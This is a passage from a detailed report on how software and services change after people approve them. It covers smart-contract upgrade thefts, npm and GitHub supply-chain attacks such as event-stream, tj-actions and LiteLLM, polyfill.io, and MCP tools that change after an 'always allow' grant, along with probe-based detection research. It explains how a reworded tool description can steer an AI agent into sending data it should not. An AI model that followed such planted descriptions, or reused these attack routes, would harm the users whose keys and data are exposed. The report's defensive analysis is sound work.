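| Somebody installed malicious code | 14 | Radiant, $58 million |
| New code contained a logic error | 12 | SafeMoon, $8 million |
| New code did not fit existing data or other contracts | 7 | EFVault, $5.1 million |
| Somebody skipped or mishandled a setup step | 4 | Ronin Bridge, $12 million |

The incidents involved more than $400 million in total. That sum appears to include about $110 million that users of the lending service Aave could not access for a week because of an upgrade, but did not lose.

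Malicious code accounted for about $115 million in losses, most of it from Radiant, a lending service, and Meerkat Finance, which lost $32 million. Most of the 14 cases followed the theft of a private key that could authorize upgrades. Radiant required several people to sign, but the attackers had obtained enough keys. At Wilder World, one compromised governance contract led to malicious upgrades of eight others. Two cases, including Meerkat, were *rug pulls*, in which the operators turn a trusted contract against its users. In two more, the malicious upgrade passed a vote, and in another, anyone could call the upgrade function.

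The new code was usually short. It typically let one particular address withdraw everything, either by replacing the whole contract or by adding a function to code that otherwise worked as before. Wang and colleagues found similar code in 3,065 upgrades in their dataset. They warn that such code can have legitimate uses, so 3,065 is the number of upgrades that gave somebody the power to take assets, not the number of thefts.

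In other cases, developers added vulnerabilities by accident. SafeMoon, a token project, added a function for creating new tokens and intended to restrict it to approved accounts. A stray exclamation mark, which means "not" in the programming language, reversed the rule, so only unapproved accounts could create tokens. At XBridge, two upgrades each added half of a vulnerability.

Proxies can also cause bugs that a fresh contract would not have, because the new code uses data stored by the old code. EFVault, a service that managed deposits, had used one storage slot for the maximum deposit, a very large number. A later version used the same slot for a multiplier in its valuations, but nobody updated the number already there. The contract then calculated enormous profits, which somebody withdrew.

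A mistake by developers can also let an attacker upgrade a contract. Liu and colleagues describe how Pike Finance, a lending service, lost about $300,000 in April 2024 to an attacker who exploited a bug, then upgraded its contract to fix it. The upgrade shifted the positions of variables in storage, so the contract no longer correctly read the record that its setup was complete. A second attacker used this error to become administrator, installed a malicious version and took another $1.6 million.

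It can be hard to tell from the code whether a harmful upgrade was a mistake or deliberate. At Ankr, a company that issues tokens, an upgrade removed the restriction on who could create new tokens, and somebody exploited the change immediately. Wang and colleagues classify this as a logic error but say it may have been deliberate.

Another careful reading of the new code might well have caught the exclamation mark error in SafeMoon's contract, but a company's code review can't stop an attacker with a stolen key from installing code the reviewers never see.

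### A token allowance after an upgrade

Before the router can exchange Maya's tokens, she has to let it withdraw them. She calls the token contract's `approve` function and allows the router to spend 10,000 tokens. The token contract records Maya's address, the router's address and the number 10,000. She exchanges 100 tokens, and the number falls to 9,900. She doesn't use the router again.

A year later the administrator upgrades the router from V1 to V2. The token contract's record still contains Maya, R and 9,900, because it never included the code behind R. If V2 contains a function that withdraws tokens from anyone who has given R an allowance, the token contract will compare the withdrawal with its record and allow it, as designed.

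The amount at risk is the smaller of Maya's remaining allowance and her balance:

| Allowance Maya gave | Left after one exchange of 100 | V2 could take if she holds 3,000 | V2 could take if she holds 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 9,900 | 3,000 | 9,900 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 3,000 | 20,000 |

V2 can also take tokens that Maya acquires after the upgrade. If she holds 3,000 tokens when the upgrade happens and V2 takes them all, an allowance of 6,900 remains. If she buys 5,000 more tokens the following month, V2 could take those too. With an unlimited allowance, V2 could keep taking new tokens until she withdrew the allowance.

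In June 2023, an attacker got a malicious code upgrade through the voting process of Atlantis Loans, a lending service. According to Wang and colleagues, the attacker used it to take tokens that users had allowed the contract to spend. The loss was about $1 million.

Large allowances are mainly for convenience. Approving a withdrawal and then making an exchange normally takes two transactions, each with its own fee, so people often approve more than they need and skip the first step next time. EIP-7702 may help, despite its early misuse, because it lets an ordinary account combine the two steps in one transaction. This makes it easier to approve only the amount being exchanged, so that no allowance remains.

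### Socket, January 2024

Users of Socket, a service for moving tokens between blockchains, lost money through leftover allowances without any hostile upgrade. Socket's main contract, the Gateway, used a set of modules, and an administrator could add new ones. Users gave their token allowances to the Gateway, so every module added later could use them.

On 16 January 2024 an attacker exploited a new module for exchanging tokens. According to Socket's incident report, the module passed on its caller's instructions without checking them properly. The attacker could therefore make the Gateway withdraw tokens from people who had given it unlimited allowances. Rekt's *Socket* notes that two security firms had audited the company's contracts, but neither audit had covered the module, which was three days old.

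The attacker took about $3.3 million in two transactions, at 7:11 and 7:13 p.m. Socket's staff learned of the theft at 7:19 and had disabled the module on every blockchain by 7:25. According to Bridge Incident Registry's *SOCKET 2024 Gateway approval exploit*, the company reported recovering 1,032 ether a week later.

The size of the allowances determined who lost money. Socket's default was a limited allowance, and the security firm Halborn estimates that the theft affected only about 200 users, which works out to an average loss of roughly $16,500. The wallet apps Rainbow and Zeal, which used Socket, requested permission only for the amount of each transfer. Their users escaped the theft, according to Blockworks' *Socket Tech security breach affects multiple dapps and wallets*.

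The people who lost money had approved the Gateway before the faulty module existed, so even a careful reading of its code at the time would not have revealed the flaw. Socket had reviewed the module, but its staff deployed one version before the review and merged a different version into the project's code afterward. When the administrator added the module to the Gateway, they used the earlier version's address.

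## How does an approved software dependency come to contain different code?

An ordinary software project can get new code without anybody on the project editing a line, because the installer chooses which dependency versions to fetch each time somebody sets the project up. A smart contract, by contrast, runs new code only after somebody sends a transaction that changes something.

### From a name to running code

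Suppose the developer from the `deploy.sh` example builds the company's website with an imaginary JavaScript package named `page-maker`. The project's configuration file contains this line:

`"page-maker": "^2.3.0"`

The AI assistant asks to run `npm install`. The developer looks at the file, recognizes the package and agrees. The installer, npm, shares its name with the public *registry* from which it downloads packages. It works like this:

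1. It reads the line to see which versions are acceptable. The caret means "compatible with", so `^2.3.0` accepts 2.3.0 and any later version below 3.0.0.
2. It asks the registry which versions exist and normally takes the newest one that fits, in this case 2.3.4.
3. It reads the list inside `page-maker` 2.3.4, which includes another imaginary package, `color-names`, with the range `^1.1.0`. It chooses a version of `color-names`, reads that package's list, and continues until it has a version of everything.
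4. It copies all the files into the project. Some packages come with a script that can run immediately, during installation. Other code waits until a program loads it.

The developer never typed the name `color-names` and may not know that the website uses it. It is a *transitive dependency*, code that an approved package brings in through its own references.

Suppose the developer installs the project on Monday, the author of `color-names` publishes version 1.1.3 on Wednesday, and a colleague installs the project on a new computer on Thursday.

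| | Monday | Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| Line in the project | `page-maker` ^2.3.0 | `page-maker` ^2.3.0 |
| Version of `page-maker` installed | 2.3.4 | 2.3.4 |
| Line in `page-maker` | `color-names` ^1.1.0 | `color-names` ^1.1.0 |
| Version of `color-names` installed | 1.1.2 | 1.1.3 |

Thursday's website contains code that did not exist on Monday, although nobody changed the project or `page-maker`. Replacing `^2.3.0` with exactly `2.3.4` would not have prevented this, because the change was in a package that `page-maker` depends on. A *lockfile*, which records every version the installer chose on Monday, would have kept the new code out if the installer had followed it on Thursday.

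Most of these changes are welcome. Version 1.1.3 probably fixes a bug, and version ranges let thousands of projects receive the fix without editing anything. By convention, an author raises the first number when a new version might break other people's code and one of the later numbers when it should not. But the author chooses the number, and npm does not test whether 1.1.3 behaves like 1.1.2.

Few people could read everything an installer brings in. A modern application has hundreds or thousands of dependencies, and its developers did not write the vast majority of its code, according to *A Systematic Analysis of the Event-Stream Incident* (Arvanitis, Ntousakis and colleagues, 2022).

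Approving a package's installation can also mean allowing its code to run. In May 2026 an attacker published a malicious version of `mistralai`, a Python package for using the French company Mistral's AI models. LiteLLM, which makes software for calling language models, told its users that the malicious code ran only when a program loaded the package. LiteLLM itself was attacked in March and October that year. One of the two malicious versions from March, and the only one from October, contained a file that Python runs whenever any Python program starts, so installing either one exposed a machine even if nobody on it ever used LiteLLM.

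### References that can move

A version range is one of several common references that can lead to different code later:

| Reference | Example | What changes the code |
|---|---|---|
| Version range | `^2.3.0` | Somebody publishes a new version within the range |
| Git branch | `main` | Somebody adds a change to the branch |
| Git tag | `v45` | Somebody moves the tag |
| Container tag | `latest` | Somebody uploads a new image under the same tag |
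| Installed browser extension | Its entry in the browser's store | The publisher releases an update |

Most projects keep their files and history in Git. Git identifies each saved state of a project, called a *commit*, by a digest. People rarely type digests, so Git also lets them name commits. A *branch* is a name that moves forward with each new commit, so a project that depends on another project's `main` branch gets the newest commit on that branch.

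A Git *tag* usually marks a release. Anyone with sufficient rights over the repository can move a tag such as `v45.0.7` to a different commit, even though people expect it to stay where it is. The npm registry doesn't let a publisher reuse a published version number, so an exact version number on npm keeps leading to the same files.

A *container image* is a program packed with nearly everything it needs to run. Publishers give each image one or more tags, and they routinely move the `latest` tag to the new image at every release. A server that fetches `latest` each time it restarts may run a new version that nobody at the company has chosen.

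A user approves a browser extension once, and the browser usually installs later versions in the background. Chrome asks again if an update needs a permission that requires a new warning, such as access to every website the user visits. The approval restricts the extension's permissions but not changes to its code, so an extension that could already read every page can start using that data differently after an update.

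### event-stream, 2018

In 2018 more than 1,500 other packages depended on `event-stream`, a JavaScript package for working with streams of data, and people downloaded it about 1.5 million times a week. Its author, Dominic Tarr, had written over 450 packages and had not used this one for years. That summer a stranger with the username right9ctrl emailed him and offered to maintain it. "So I gave it to him," Tarr wrote in a comment quoted in eWeek's *Node.js Event-Stream Hack Exposes Supply Chain Security Risks*.

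According to Arvanitis and colleagues, the new maintainer first updated dependencies, improved the examples and tidied the description, then released version 3.3.5. On 9 September the maintainer made `event-stream` depend on a new package, `flatmap-stream`, with the version range `^0.1.0`, and released version 3.3.6. The maintainer then removed the dependency and released version 4.0.0.

Anyone who checked the newest version of `event-stream`, 4.0.0, would now have found nothing wrong with it. But many projects specified `^3.3.5`, which excludes 4.0.0, so they still got 3.3.6. On 5 October, version 0.1.1 of `flatmap-stream` came out with malicious code. It fell within the range `^0.1.0` that `event-stream` 3.3.6 allowed, so new installations of those projects began to include it.

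A careful reviewer could have read all of `event-stream` 3.3.6 in September without finding the malicious code, because it arrived 26 days later in a different package. The code was hard to read even after it arrived in October, because its author had compressed and encrypted it.

The code did nothing on most machines. It targeted Copay, a Bitcoin wallet, and took account details and private keys from people who held more than 100 bitcoin or 1,000 bitcoin cash. Copay's developers at first said no public version of the wallet contained it. They later confirmed that versions 5.0.2 to 5.1.0 did, according to npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018). The people at risk had approved a wallet app and had probably never heard of `event-stream`.

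A developer found the first sign by accident. On 29 October, this user of `nodemon`, a programming tool that depended on `event-stream`, reported a strange warning about an outdated function, which the malicious code was calling. Another developer worked out the cause and reported it publicly on 20 November. npm's staff say they learned of it on the morning of 26 November, when they removed both packages. The malicious code had been available for 52 days, including more than three weeks after the warning was first reported.

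CNCF's *The event-stream vulnerability*, an entry in a catalog of such attacks, roughly estimates that over 12 million downloads were affected. That equals eight weeks at 1.5 million downloads a week, so it counts every download of `event-stream` as the bad version, even though projects on 4.0.0 or pinned to older versions did not receive it. Arvanitis and colleagues report that the theft directly affected several Copay users.

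In *statement on event-stream compromise*, Tarr (dominictarr, 2018) warned that many other modules in people's projects had probably become a burden to their authors too. He had written his own modules for fun and given them away because that was easy.

### tj-actions/changed-files, March 2025

GitHub hosts many projects' repositories and can run jobs automatically when somebody changes a project. These jobs test, build and publish software, so they often have access to passwords and keys, called *secrets*. Developers can assemble a job from ready-made steps called *actions*, each with its own repository. One popular action, `tj-actions/changed-files`, lists the files that a change touches. A project might refer to it as `tj-actions/changed-files@v45`, where `v45` is a Git tag.

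On 14 March 2025 an attacker moved the action's tags to a single malicious commit. Esler (2025) reports in *tj-action/changed-files GitHub action was compromised*, a message to a security mailing list, that this happened at 16:57 UTC and affected all 361 tagged versions. The commit was labelled "lock file maintenance", a routine chore. Any project that used one of these tags then ran the new code in its next job. The code searched the machine's memory for secrets and wrote them into the job's log, which anyone can read if the project is public.

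OSV's *CVE-2025-30066* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, lists the affected tags as `v1` through `v45.0.7`. A team that had read the code of `v45.0.7` and named that exact tag therefore got the same malicious code as a team that had named `v1` years before. Neither team's own files changed. With `event-stream`, a reviewer could have noticed a new version number, but here the attacker replaced versions that were already in use. Projects that had named the action by a commit's digest kept running the old code.

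The security firm StepSecurity, which sells software that monitors the network connections of such jobs, noticed first. Sharma (2025), in *Harden-Runner detection*, reports that the software flagged a connection to an unexpected address. BeyondMachines (2025), a security news site, puts the detection at 16:00 UTC, almost an hour before Esler's time for the malicious commit, so at least one of these times must be wrong. GitHub removed the action at 14:00 the next day, about 21 hours after the commit, and a clean version was back by 22:00.

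CIRCL (2025), a Luxembourg response center that republishes GitHub's advisory, reports that over 23,000 repositories were affected, though this appears to be the number that used the action. A project lost secrets only if one of its jobs ran during those 21 hours. The leak was much worse for public projects, because anyone can read their logs. CISA (2025), the US cybersecurity agency, told organizations to replace any exposed secrets immediately.

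Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, traced the attack back to November 2024 and found that its first target was Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. The 21 hours cover only the later stage, when the attack spread beyond Coinbase.

### LiteLLM, October 2026

LiteLLM lets a program call more than 100 language models through one interface. Many companies run it as a shared gateway and store their keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers in it, so an attacker who gets into that machine can take all the keys.

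Attackers compromised the LiteLLM package twice in 2026. The first attack began on 19 March, when attackers moved 76 of the 77 release tags of `trivy-action`, according to Trend Micro. This separate project runs the security scanner Trivy, which LiteLLM used in its own automated jobs. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* explains how this gave the attackers LiteLLM's *publishing token*, the credential for uploading new versions to PyPI, the main registry for Python packages.

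Five days later the attackers uploaded two malicious versions, which were available for about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). A user named McMahon noticed when his computer ran out of memory soon after he started Python. A bug in the malicious code made it start new copies of itself over and over. People who ran LiteLLM's official container image were safe because LiteLLM had *pinned* the packages in it, which means it specified a fixed version of each.

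By 30 March, LiteLLM had built a new release pipeline (the automated steps that turn source code into a published package) with isolated environments and stricter checks. According to LiteLLM, that pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0, on 21 October.

LiteLLM published a post-mortem two days later. In *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, Mateo Wang (2026) traces the attack to a file that someone added to a public repository on 27 May. The file contained the master key to an experimental system for running AI agents. The company quickly spotted the mistake, overwrote the file and listed the exposed keys for cancellation, but never canceled the master key.

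On 10 October, 136 days after the leak, the attacker used that key to enter the agent system. There they found a GitHub token that the agents used to propose code changes. It belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organization, and nobody had limited what it could do. The attacker used it to obtain the tokens of two more engineers.

The attacker then tried to make the release pipeline fetch its code from a malicious repository. They first submitted this as an ordinary proposed change but could not get the required approval, so they used the owner's token to turn off that requirement and made the change.

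A release also needed approval. Normally, an authorized engineer had to start it, and a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office had to approve it. Earlier that week, the company had relaxed the rule to get bug fixes out faster, so that any engineer could start a release and any other engineer could approve it. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. LiteLLM's records would have shown two engineers following the procedure, although neither had seen the code.

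The company's usual rule might not have helped. As Wang points out, an attacker with an owner's token could have relaxed or removed the requirement. Wang and Oliver Jensen, LiteLLM's security director, believe the attacker used separate accounts mainly to stand out less in the logs.

The malicious version appeared on PyPI at about 11:40 UTC. LiteLLM's staff learned of it shortly before 13:00 and had blocked it there by 13:23. Removing the container images took until 14:20 because colleagues had to wake the people with access to that registry.

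The bad version reached people who relied on movable references. PyTorchKR's *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, says it affected people who installed the package from PyPI without pinning a version and people who ran a container image tagged `v1.107.0`, `latest`, `main-latest` or `main-stable`. All four tags led to the same infected image, even `main-stable`, which sounds like the cautious choice. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the malicious code collected cloud credentials, passwords saved in browsers and the gateway's stored keys, and installed a back door.

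### Four routes to the same result

| Case | How the attacker got in | How somebody noticed | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| `event-stream`, 2018 | The owner handed over the package | An odd warning in another tool | 52 days |
| `tj-actions`, 2025 | The attacker moved existing tags | Unexpected network traffic | About 21 hours |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | The attacker stole a publishing token | A user's computer ran out of memory | About 40 minutes |
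| LiteLLM, October 2026 | The attacker redirected the official build | Staff learned of it after more than an hour | 1 hour 44 minutes on PyPI, 2 hours 34 minutes for containers |

The times get much shorter after 2018, but four cases are too few to show that detection has improved. The malicious code in `event-stream` activated only in Copay, while the later attacks tried to steal from every machine they reached. In two of the four cases, somebody noticed because the attacker had made a programming mistake or used an outdated function. Better-written malicious code might have gone unnoticed for longer, and the table leaves out any attack that nobody has noticed.

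The routes also leave different traces for a user deciding whether to trust an update. When an attacker publishes a new version with a stolen token, it comes from the legitimate account, but the project's public repository may contain no matching release, which a careful user could check. A transfer of ownership removes even that discrepancy. The new maintainer of `event-stream` was authorized to publish it, so a check that the release came from an authorized person would have passed.

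Many teams review each new version of a dependency before they adopt it, but this doesn't catch a tag that has been moved to different code, because the version number stays the same. A compromised build is hard to detect because everything about the release looks proper. LiteLLM's October version had a new number, came from the official pipeline and carried the project's genuine signature, which showed only that the pipeline had produced the package.

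Attackers also combine these routes. In the March attack on LiteLLM, they moved tags in the Trivy project to steal LiteLLM's publishing token. LiteLLM's users therefore depended on how well Trivy's maintainers secured their repository, though few of those users would have had any reason to think about Trivy.

Both of the 2026 attacks on LiteLLM depended on an exposed credential that its owners had tried, or at least planned, to replace. Somebody stole a token from Trivy's automated jobs in late February. Trivy's developers disclosed the theft on 1 March and began issuing new credentials, but they did not replace all the old ones at once, and later said that the attackers might have seen some of the new ones. A credential can keep working much as a standing approval does, and LiteLLM's master key remained valid from May to October.

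### Updates and newly created packages

An attacker can also publish a malicious package under a new name, often one similar to a popular package's, and wait for people to install it by mistake. Installing it adds an unfamiliar name to the project, so an overseer has at least one chance to question it, whereas an update to a trusted package arrives under a name that is already approved.

In 2026, attacks have compromised many trusted packages at once, mainly because of *worms*, malicious programs that spread by themselves. A worm named Shai-Hulud steals credentials from a developer's machine and uses them to publish infected versions of the packages the developer maintains. When other developers install those versions, the worm does the same from their machines. On 11 May, researchers at the security firm Aikido found a variant in more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages, including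 `mistralai`. The same month, people claiming to belong to TeamPCP, the group that Trend Micro blames for the attack on Trivy, published the worm's source code, and others began to make their own versions.

The ChainDrop worm spread in early August. The attackers took over the GitHub account of the maintainer of Keyv and Cacheable, two widely used packages for storing temporary data. TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* reports that Aikido counted at least 868 infected packages and 1,381 infected versions. The headline's figure is the number of versions, not packages. Together, the packages normally get two billion downloads a month, but the number of people who installed an infected version must be far smaller.

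These totals leave out newly created malicious packages, so they do not give the share of all attacks that come through trusted ones. That share would also depend heavily on how attacks are counted. ChainDrop could count as one attack, 868 packages or 1,381 versions, and if packages are counted, a single worm could add more to the total than hundreds of separate attempts with lookalike names. Some attacks also involve both a new malicious package and a trusted one. The malicious code in the `event-stream` attack was in `flatmap-stream`, a new package that hardly anyone would have installed by choice, and it reached its victims through an update to a package they already used.

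## What can a remote service change, and can its users tell?

The operator of a remote service can fix a bug, switch to another data supplier, sell the business or start keeping customers' messages, all without changing the URL. Callers see only the service's replies, whereas installing a package gives a team a copy that someone could inspect, though hardly anyone does.

### polyfill.io, 2024

A *polyfill* is JavaScript that supplies a function newer websites rely on but older browsers lack. The service at polyfill.io sent each browser only the polyfills it needed. To use the service, a site's owner added one line containing its URL to a page. Every visitor's browser then fetched the script from polyfill.io and ran it with full access to that page.

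Andrew Betts created the service but never owned the domain. In February 2024, Funnull, a Chinese company, bought the domain and took over the project's GitHub account. Betts publicly urged site owners to remove the script at once. Cloudflare and Fastly, two companies that deliver web content, set up safe copies at their own addresses. On 25 June, the security firm Sansec reported that the script was sending some visitors on phones to a sports betting site, and that more than 100,000 websites were using the service. The registrar suspended the domain two days later.

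The sale was public, so a site owner who followed the news had four months to act. But many had probably added the line years before and forgotten it, and the sale changed nothing on their own sites.

The script reached visitors' browsers, where anybody could have inspected it, but there was no single correct file to compare it with because the service was designed to send different code to different browsers. Sansec also found that the malicious code ran only on certain mobile devices at certain hours and did nothing if it detected a site administrator, so an owner who checked the site from an office computer would have seen nothing wrong.

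### What an MCP client sees

Suppose the developer with the company website connects the AI assistant to an imaginary remote MCP server that checks web pages for broken links. The part of the assistant's software that talks to the server is called the *client*. A typical client works like this:

1. The client asks the server what tools it has. The server returns a name, `check_links`, a description, "Finds broken links on a web page", and a list of the inputs the tool expects, in this case the text of a page.
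2. The client passes the description to the model, which uses it to decide when the tool would help.
3. The first time the model wants to call `check_links`, the client asks the developer, who chooses to allow it always. The client stores that choice.
4. On each later call, the client sends the server a page, and the server replies with a list of broken links.

The server's operator can later change the description, the code or both. If only the code changes, the client still receives the same description and sees no sign of the change. The new code might find more broken links or save a copy of every unpublished page. Signed tool definitions would not reveal the change, because the signature on the unchanged description would still be valid.

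Changing only the description can also do harm, because the model reads it. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) catalog 38 threats to MCP systems in *MCP-38* and point out that anyone who controls a tool's description can influence an agent without changing any code. A reworded description could lead the model to send `check_links` information it doesn't need, such as the contents of other files.

Shen and colleagues also note that MCP does not require a server to prove its identity cryptographically or to guarantee that its content is unchanged. The client trusts a URL or, for a server on the user's own machine, a file path. If someone bought the link checker's domain, as happened with polyfill.io, the buyer would probably inherit every "always allow" rule users had stored for it.

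### What the specification requires when a tool changes

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the specification's revision of 28 July 2026, allows a server's tool list to change over time. A server that offers change notices "should" send one when this happens, which means that the notice is recommended but not required. Only clients that have subscribed receive it. The notice doesn't include what changed, so a client has to fetch the list again and compare it with the earlier version.

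*Tools* contains no rule that a changed tool needs new consent. An earlier revision of the Model Context Protocol requires an application to get the user's explicit consent before calling any tool, though it notes that the protocol cannot enforce this. This leaves open whether consent to one version of a tool covers the next. Under its charter, the protocol's security group is to consider, among other tasks, whether changes after approval are "versioning, re-approval, or security events".

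A client can also be working from an old tool list. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) has each server state how long a client may reuse its list, with five minutes as an example. This duration is only a hint, and the server may change its tools sooner. If the client can't reach the server once the list has expired, it may keep using the expired list.

Servers can also label their tools, for example as read-only. The Model Context Protocol's official blog explained in March 2026 that clients must treat these labels as untrusted hints by default, since the server writes them about itself. Change notices also depend on the operator's honesty, because a dishonest operator has no reason to send them. A change to the code alone doesn't trigger a notice even when the operator is honest.

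Clients also respond differently to the notices. Sørnes and Zubiaga, in *Add support for MCP tools/list_changed notification*, describe a change to the code editor Zed that makes it reload a server's tools automatically when a notice arrives. In a Cursor forum thread, users complained that Cursor ignored such notices during a session. Neither behavior is clearly safer, because ignoring a notice leaves the model with an outdated description, while reloading automatically may give it a new one that nobody has read. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* describes a third option, software between the agent and its tools that raises an alert when a tool's definition differs from a stored copy.

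The July revision closed off one way of deceiving a reviewer. According to the Model Context Protocol's changelog, a server's tool list may no longer vary from one connection to another. It can still vary with the caller's credentials, because some users have permission to use more tools than others. A security reviewer using a separate account may therefore see a different list than an employee's assistant does, without the server breaking any rule.

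### postmark-mcp, September 2025

Businesses use Postmark to send receipts, password resets and other automatic email. In September 2025, someone unconnected with Postmark published an npm package named `postmark-mcp`, an MCP server that let an AI assistant send email through a Postmark account. The code came largely from Postmark's public project. Koi Security, the firm that exposed the package, found that the first versions worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September, added a line that sent a hidden copy of every email to an outside address.

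The package had about 1,600 downloads by the time it disappeared from npm. Koi assumed that a fifth of roughly 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, and so estimated that 300 organizations were using it. Automated systems account for many npm downloads, so the real number of organizations could be much smaller.

The tool kept its name, description and inputs, so a client that compared tool definitions would have found no difference. The tool still sent the email, so its replies stayed the same too, and the malicious line was visible only in the code.

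Like the dependencies in the previous section, this package ran on its users' own machines. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that such local servers may have direct access to the user's system, but they also leave code that somebody can read. A team that had pinned an earlier version would have been safe, and Koi could find the added line because npm had distributed it. If the operator had run the same tool on a remote server, users would have had no code to inspect, and the hidden copying might have continued for much longer.

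### How often MCP servers change

For *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) collected every entry in MCP's official public registry in August 2026. The registry held 72,606 published versions of 21,643 servers, and 8,900 of the servers had more than one version. For those, Kraishan compared each version with the next on the fields the registry records: a short description, the packages to install and any remote addresses.

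| Change between versions | Servers | Share of the 8,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Any change to these fields | 4,547 | 51.1% |
| Different description | 3,242 | 36.4% |
| Package added | 991 | 11.1% |
| Package removed | 840 | 9.4% |
| Remote address moved to another host | 370 | 4.2% |

Kraishan classifies 40.6% of the 8,900 servers as having changed "silently", meaning that the names stayed the same while the description or host changed. Usually, an author has reworded a sentence and published it under a new version number, which is less alarming than "silently" suggests. The 40.6% exactly equals the share with changed descriptions plus the share with changed hosts, so it may count servers with both changes twice.

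The 370 moves to another host look most like what happened to polyfill.io, because the same name starts leading to a different machine. Kraishan judges that most of them are "surely routine migrations", such as a developer switching hosting companies. But the registry does not record why a server moved, and users who have already installed the server get no notice of the move.

Servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a serious warning from Kraishan's code scanner. This is weak evidence that the changes themselves are dangerous, because only 56% of the warnings in a sample Kraishan checked by hand were right, and a careless developer might well produce both frequent changes and insecure code. The scanner found no planted instructions in the tool descriptions of the 14,353 servers whose code it examined, though it would have missed disguised ones.

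The 51.1% also excludes the 12,743 servers that had published only one version. If they are included, about 21% of all servers had changed. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, got a similar result from 120 snapshots of the same registry taken from 30 April to 28 July 2026. The entries of 75.2% of the servers with enough observations never changed.

Over a typical 30-day period, 11.9% of servers changed something in their entries and 3.3% changed the description. The busiest 5% of servers made 61% of all changes, and servers changed most in their first weeks. About 1.5% of servers changed on a typical day. Compounding that rate over a month would give 36%, three times the true share, because many of the changes are repeat changes to the same servers.

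An approval for an established server is therefore likely to match the server's registry entry a month later, but it may not match the tool. The registry stores no tool definitions, so its history doesn't show how the descriptions that models read have changed. Kraishan examined many servers' code, but only at one point in time, and Bharti looked only at registry entries. Bharti warns that a server whose tools behave differently under an unchanged entry would count among the stable 75%. Both studies measure how often developers update a public listing, which is useful to a company that screens the listings but is weak evidence of how often the tools themselves change.

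### Testing a tool with questions whose answers are known

A client can't read a remote tool's code, but it can record how the tool answers a set of questions and ask them again later. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, turned this idea into a procedure with a measurable chance of error. They had a harder problem in mind as well, in which several tools have the same description and the client has to find the genuine one. The procedure works like this:

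1. When somebody approves a tool, software generates up to 512 valid test inputs, called *probes*. These include extreme values, each of the listed options, and requests with and without the optional fields. The software records the tool's answers.
2. It removes details that always differ, such as timestamps and request numbers, and puts the remaining fields in a standard order.
3. Before a later use, it secretly picks some of the probes at random and sends them to each tool that might be the genuine one.
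4. It compares each new answer with the recorded one and gives the pair a distance, from 0 for identical answers to 1 for completely different ones. It then averages the distances for each tool.
5. It chooses the tool with the smallest average. If even that tool is too far from the record, or if two tools are nearly tied, it *abstains* and leaves the decision to a person or another program.

To work out how many probes this takes, suppose there are `n` original tools and `k` impostors, so the software has `n + k` candidates to test. Write `γ` for the smallest gap between the true average distance of a wrong tool and that of the right one, and `δ` for the largest acceptable chance of error. If the right tool is among the candidates, the nearest tool is the right one with probability at least `1 − δ` when the number of probes `m` satisfies

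`m > (2/γ²) log(2(n + k)/δ)`,

where `log` is the natural logarithm. The proof uses a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality. An average of `m` independent distances misses its true value by `ε` or more with probability at most `2e^(−2mε²)`. The chance that this happens to at least one of the candidates is at most `n + k` times as large. If every measured average is within `γ/2` of its true value, the right tool must still come out nearest. Setting `ε = γ/2` and keeping the total chance of a miss below `δ` gives the formula.

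For ten candidates and a 5% chance of error, the logarithm is `log 400`, or about 5.99. The software needs 48 probes if the gap between the wrong tools' answers and the real ones is 0.5, and 1,199 if the gap is 0.1. Doubling the number of candidates to 20 raises these figures only to 54 and 1,337. An attacker therefore gains much more by making one impostor's answers closer to the real ones than by adding more impostors.

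### When only one tool has the approved name

A user with an "always allow" rule normally has one tool under the approved name and wants to know whether it has changed. The formula above doesn't apply, because there is no second tool to compare it with. Chen and colleagues instead accept the tool if its average distance from the record is below a cutoff. The cutoff equals the variation that the tool showed when it was approved, plus

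`ε = √(log(2/δ)/(2m))`.

If the true average distance exceeds the normal variation by more than `2ε`, the software refuses the tool with probability at least `1 − δ`. For a tool that used to give the same answer every time, and a 5% chance of error, the formula gives these values:

| Probes | Cutoff | Distance at which refusal is at least 95% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.36 | None |
| 7 | 0.51 | None |
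| 64 | 0.17 | Above 0.34 |
| 512 | 0.06 | Above 0.12 |

Distances can't exceed 1, so a check with one probe accepts any answer. This is a practical problem for simple tools. A tool that lists the available folders, for example, takes no inputs and may allow only one probe.

Chen and colleagues tested the single-tool check on an AI agent carrying out 16 tasks. They secretly replaced four servers, including a unit converter and a medical calculator, with versions that returned some wrong values under the same names and descriptions. The check reduced the number of tasks in which wrong values reached the agent from 15 to nine, and it never rejected a genuine tool.

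The benchmark's own score showed the agent succeeding at every task, with or without the altered tools. A user who judged the tools by whether the agent finished its work would not have noticed the alteration.

All the wrong values that got past the check came from two tools. One computes a property of a grid of numbers the user stored earlier. The automatic probes referred to grids that didn't exist, so the genuine and altered tools returned the same error message. The other tool accepted only seven different probes, and none of them used the part that had changed. More automatic probes would not have helped with either tool, but someone who understood the tools could have written a better test by hand, for example by storing a grid first.

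The check needed 126,428 probe calls, while the agent made about 1,300. A simpler comparison, which scores any difference between two answers as 1, left eight tasks with wrong values and needed 8,412 probe calls. Chen and colleagues chose its settings after seeing earlier results, so it might do less well on new tools.

### Eleven weeks of real tools

Chen and colleagues also recorded the answers of 59 tools on 16 publicly available MCP servers, then repeated the same questions eleven times over eleven weeks. They fixed the version of every server. Seven tools still changed their answers by more than their normal variation:

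- Three tools reported the weather, so their answers should have changed.
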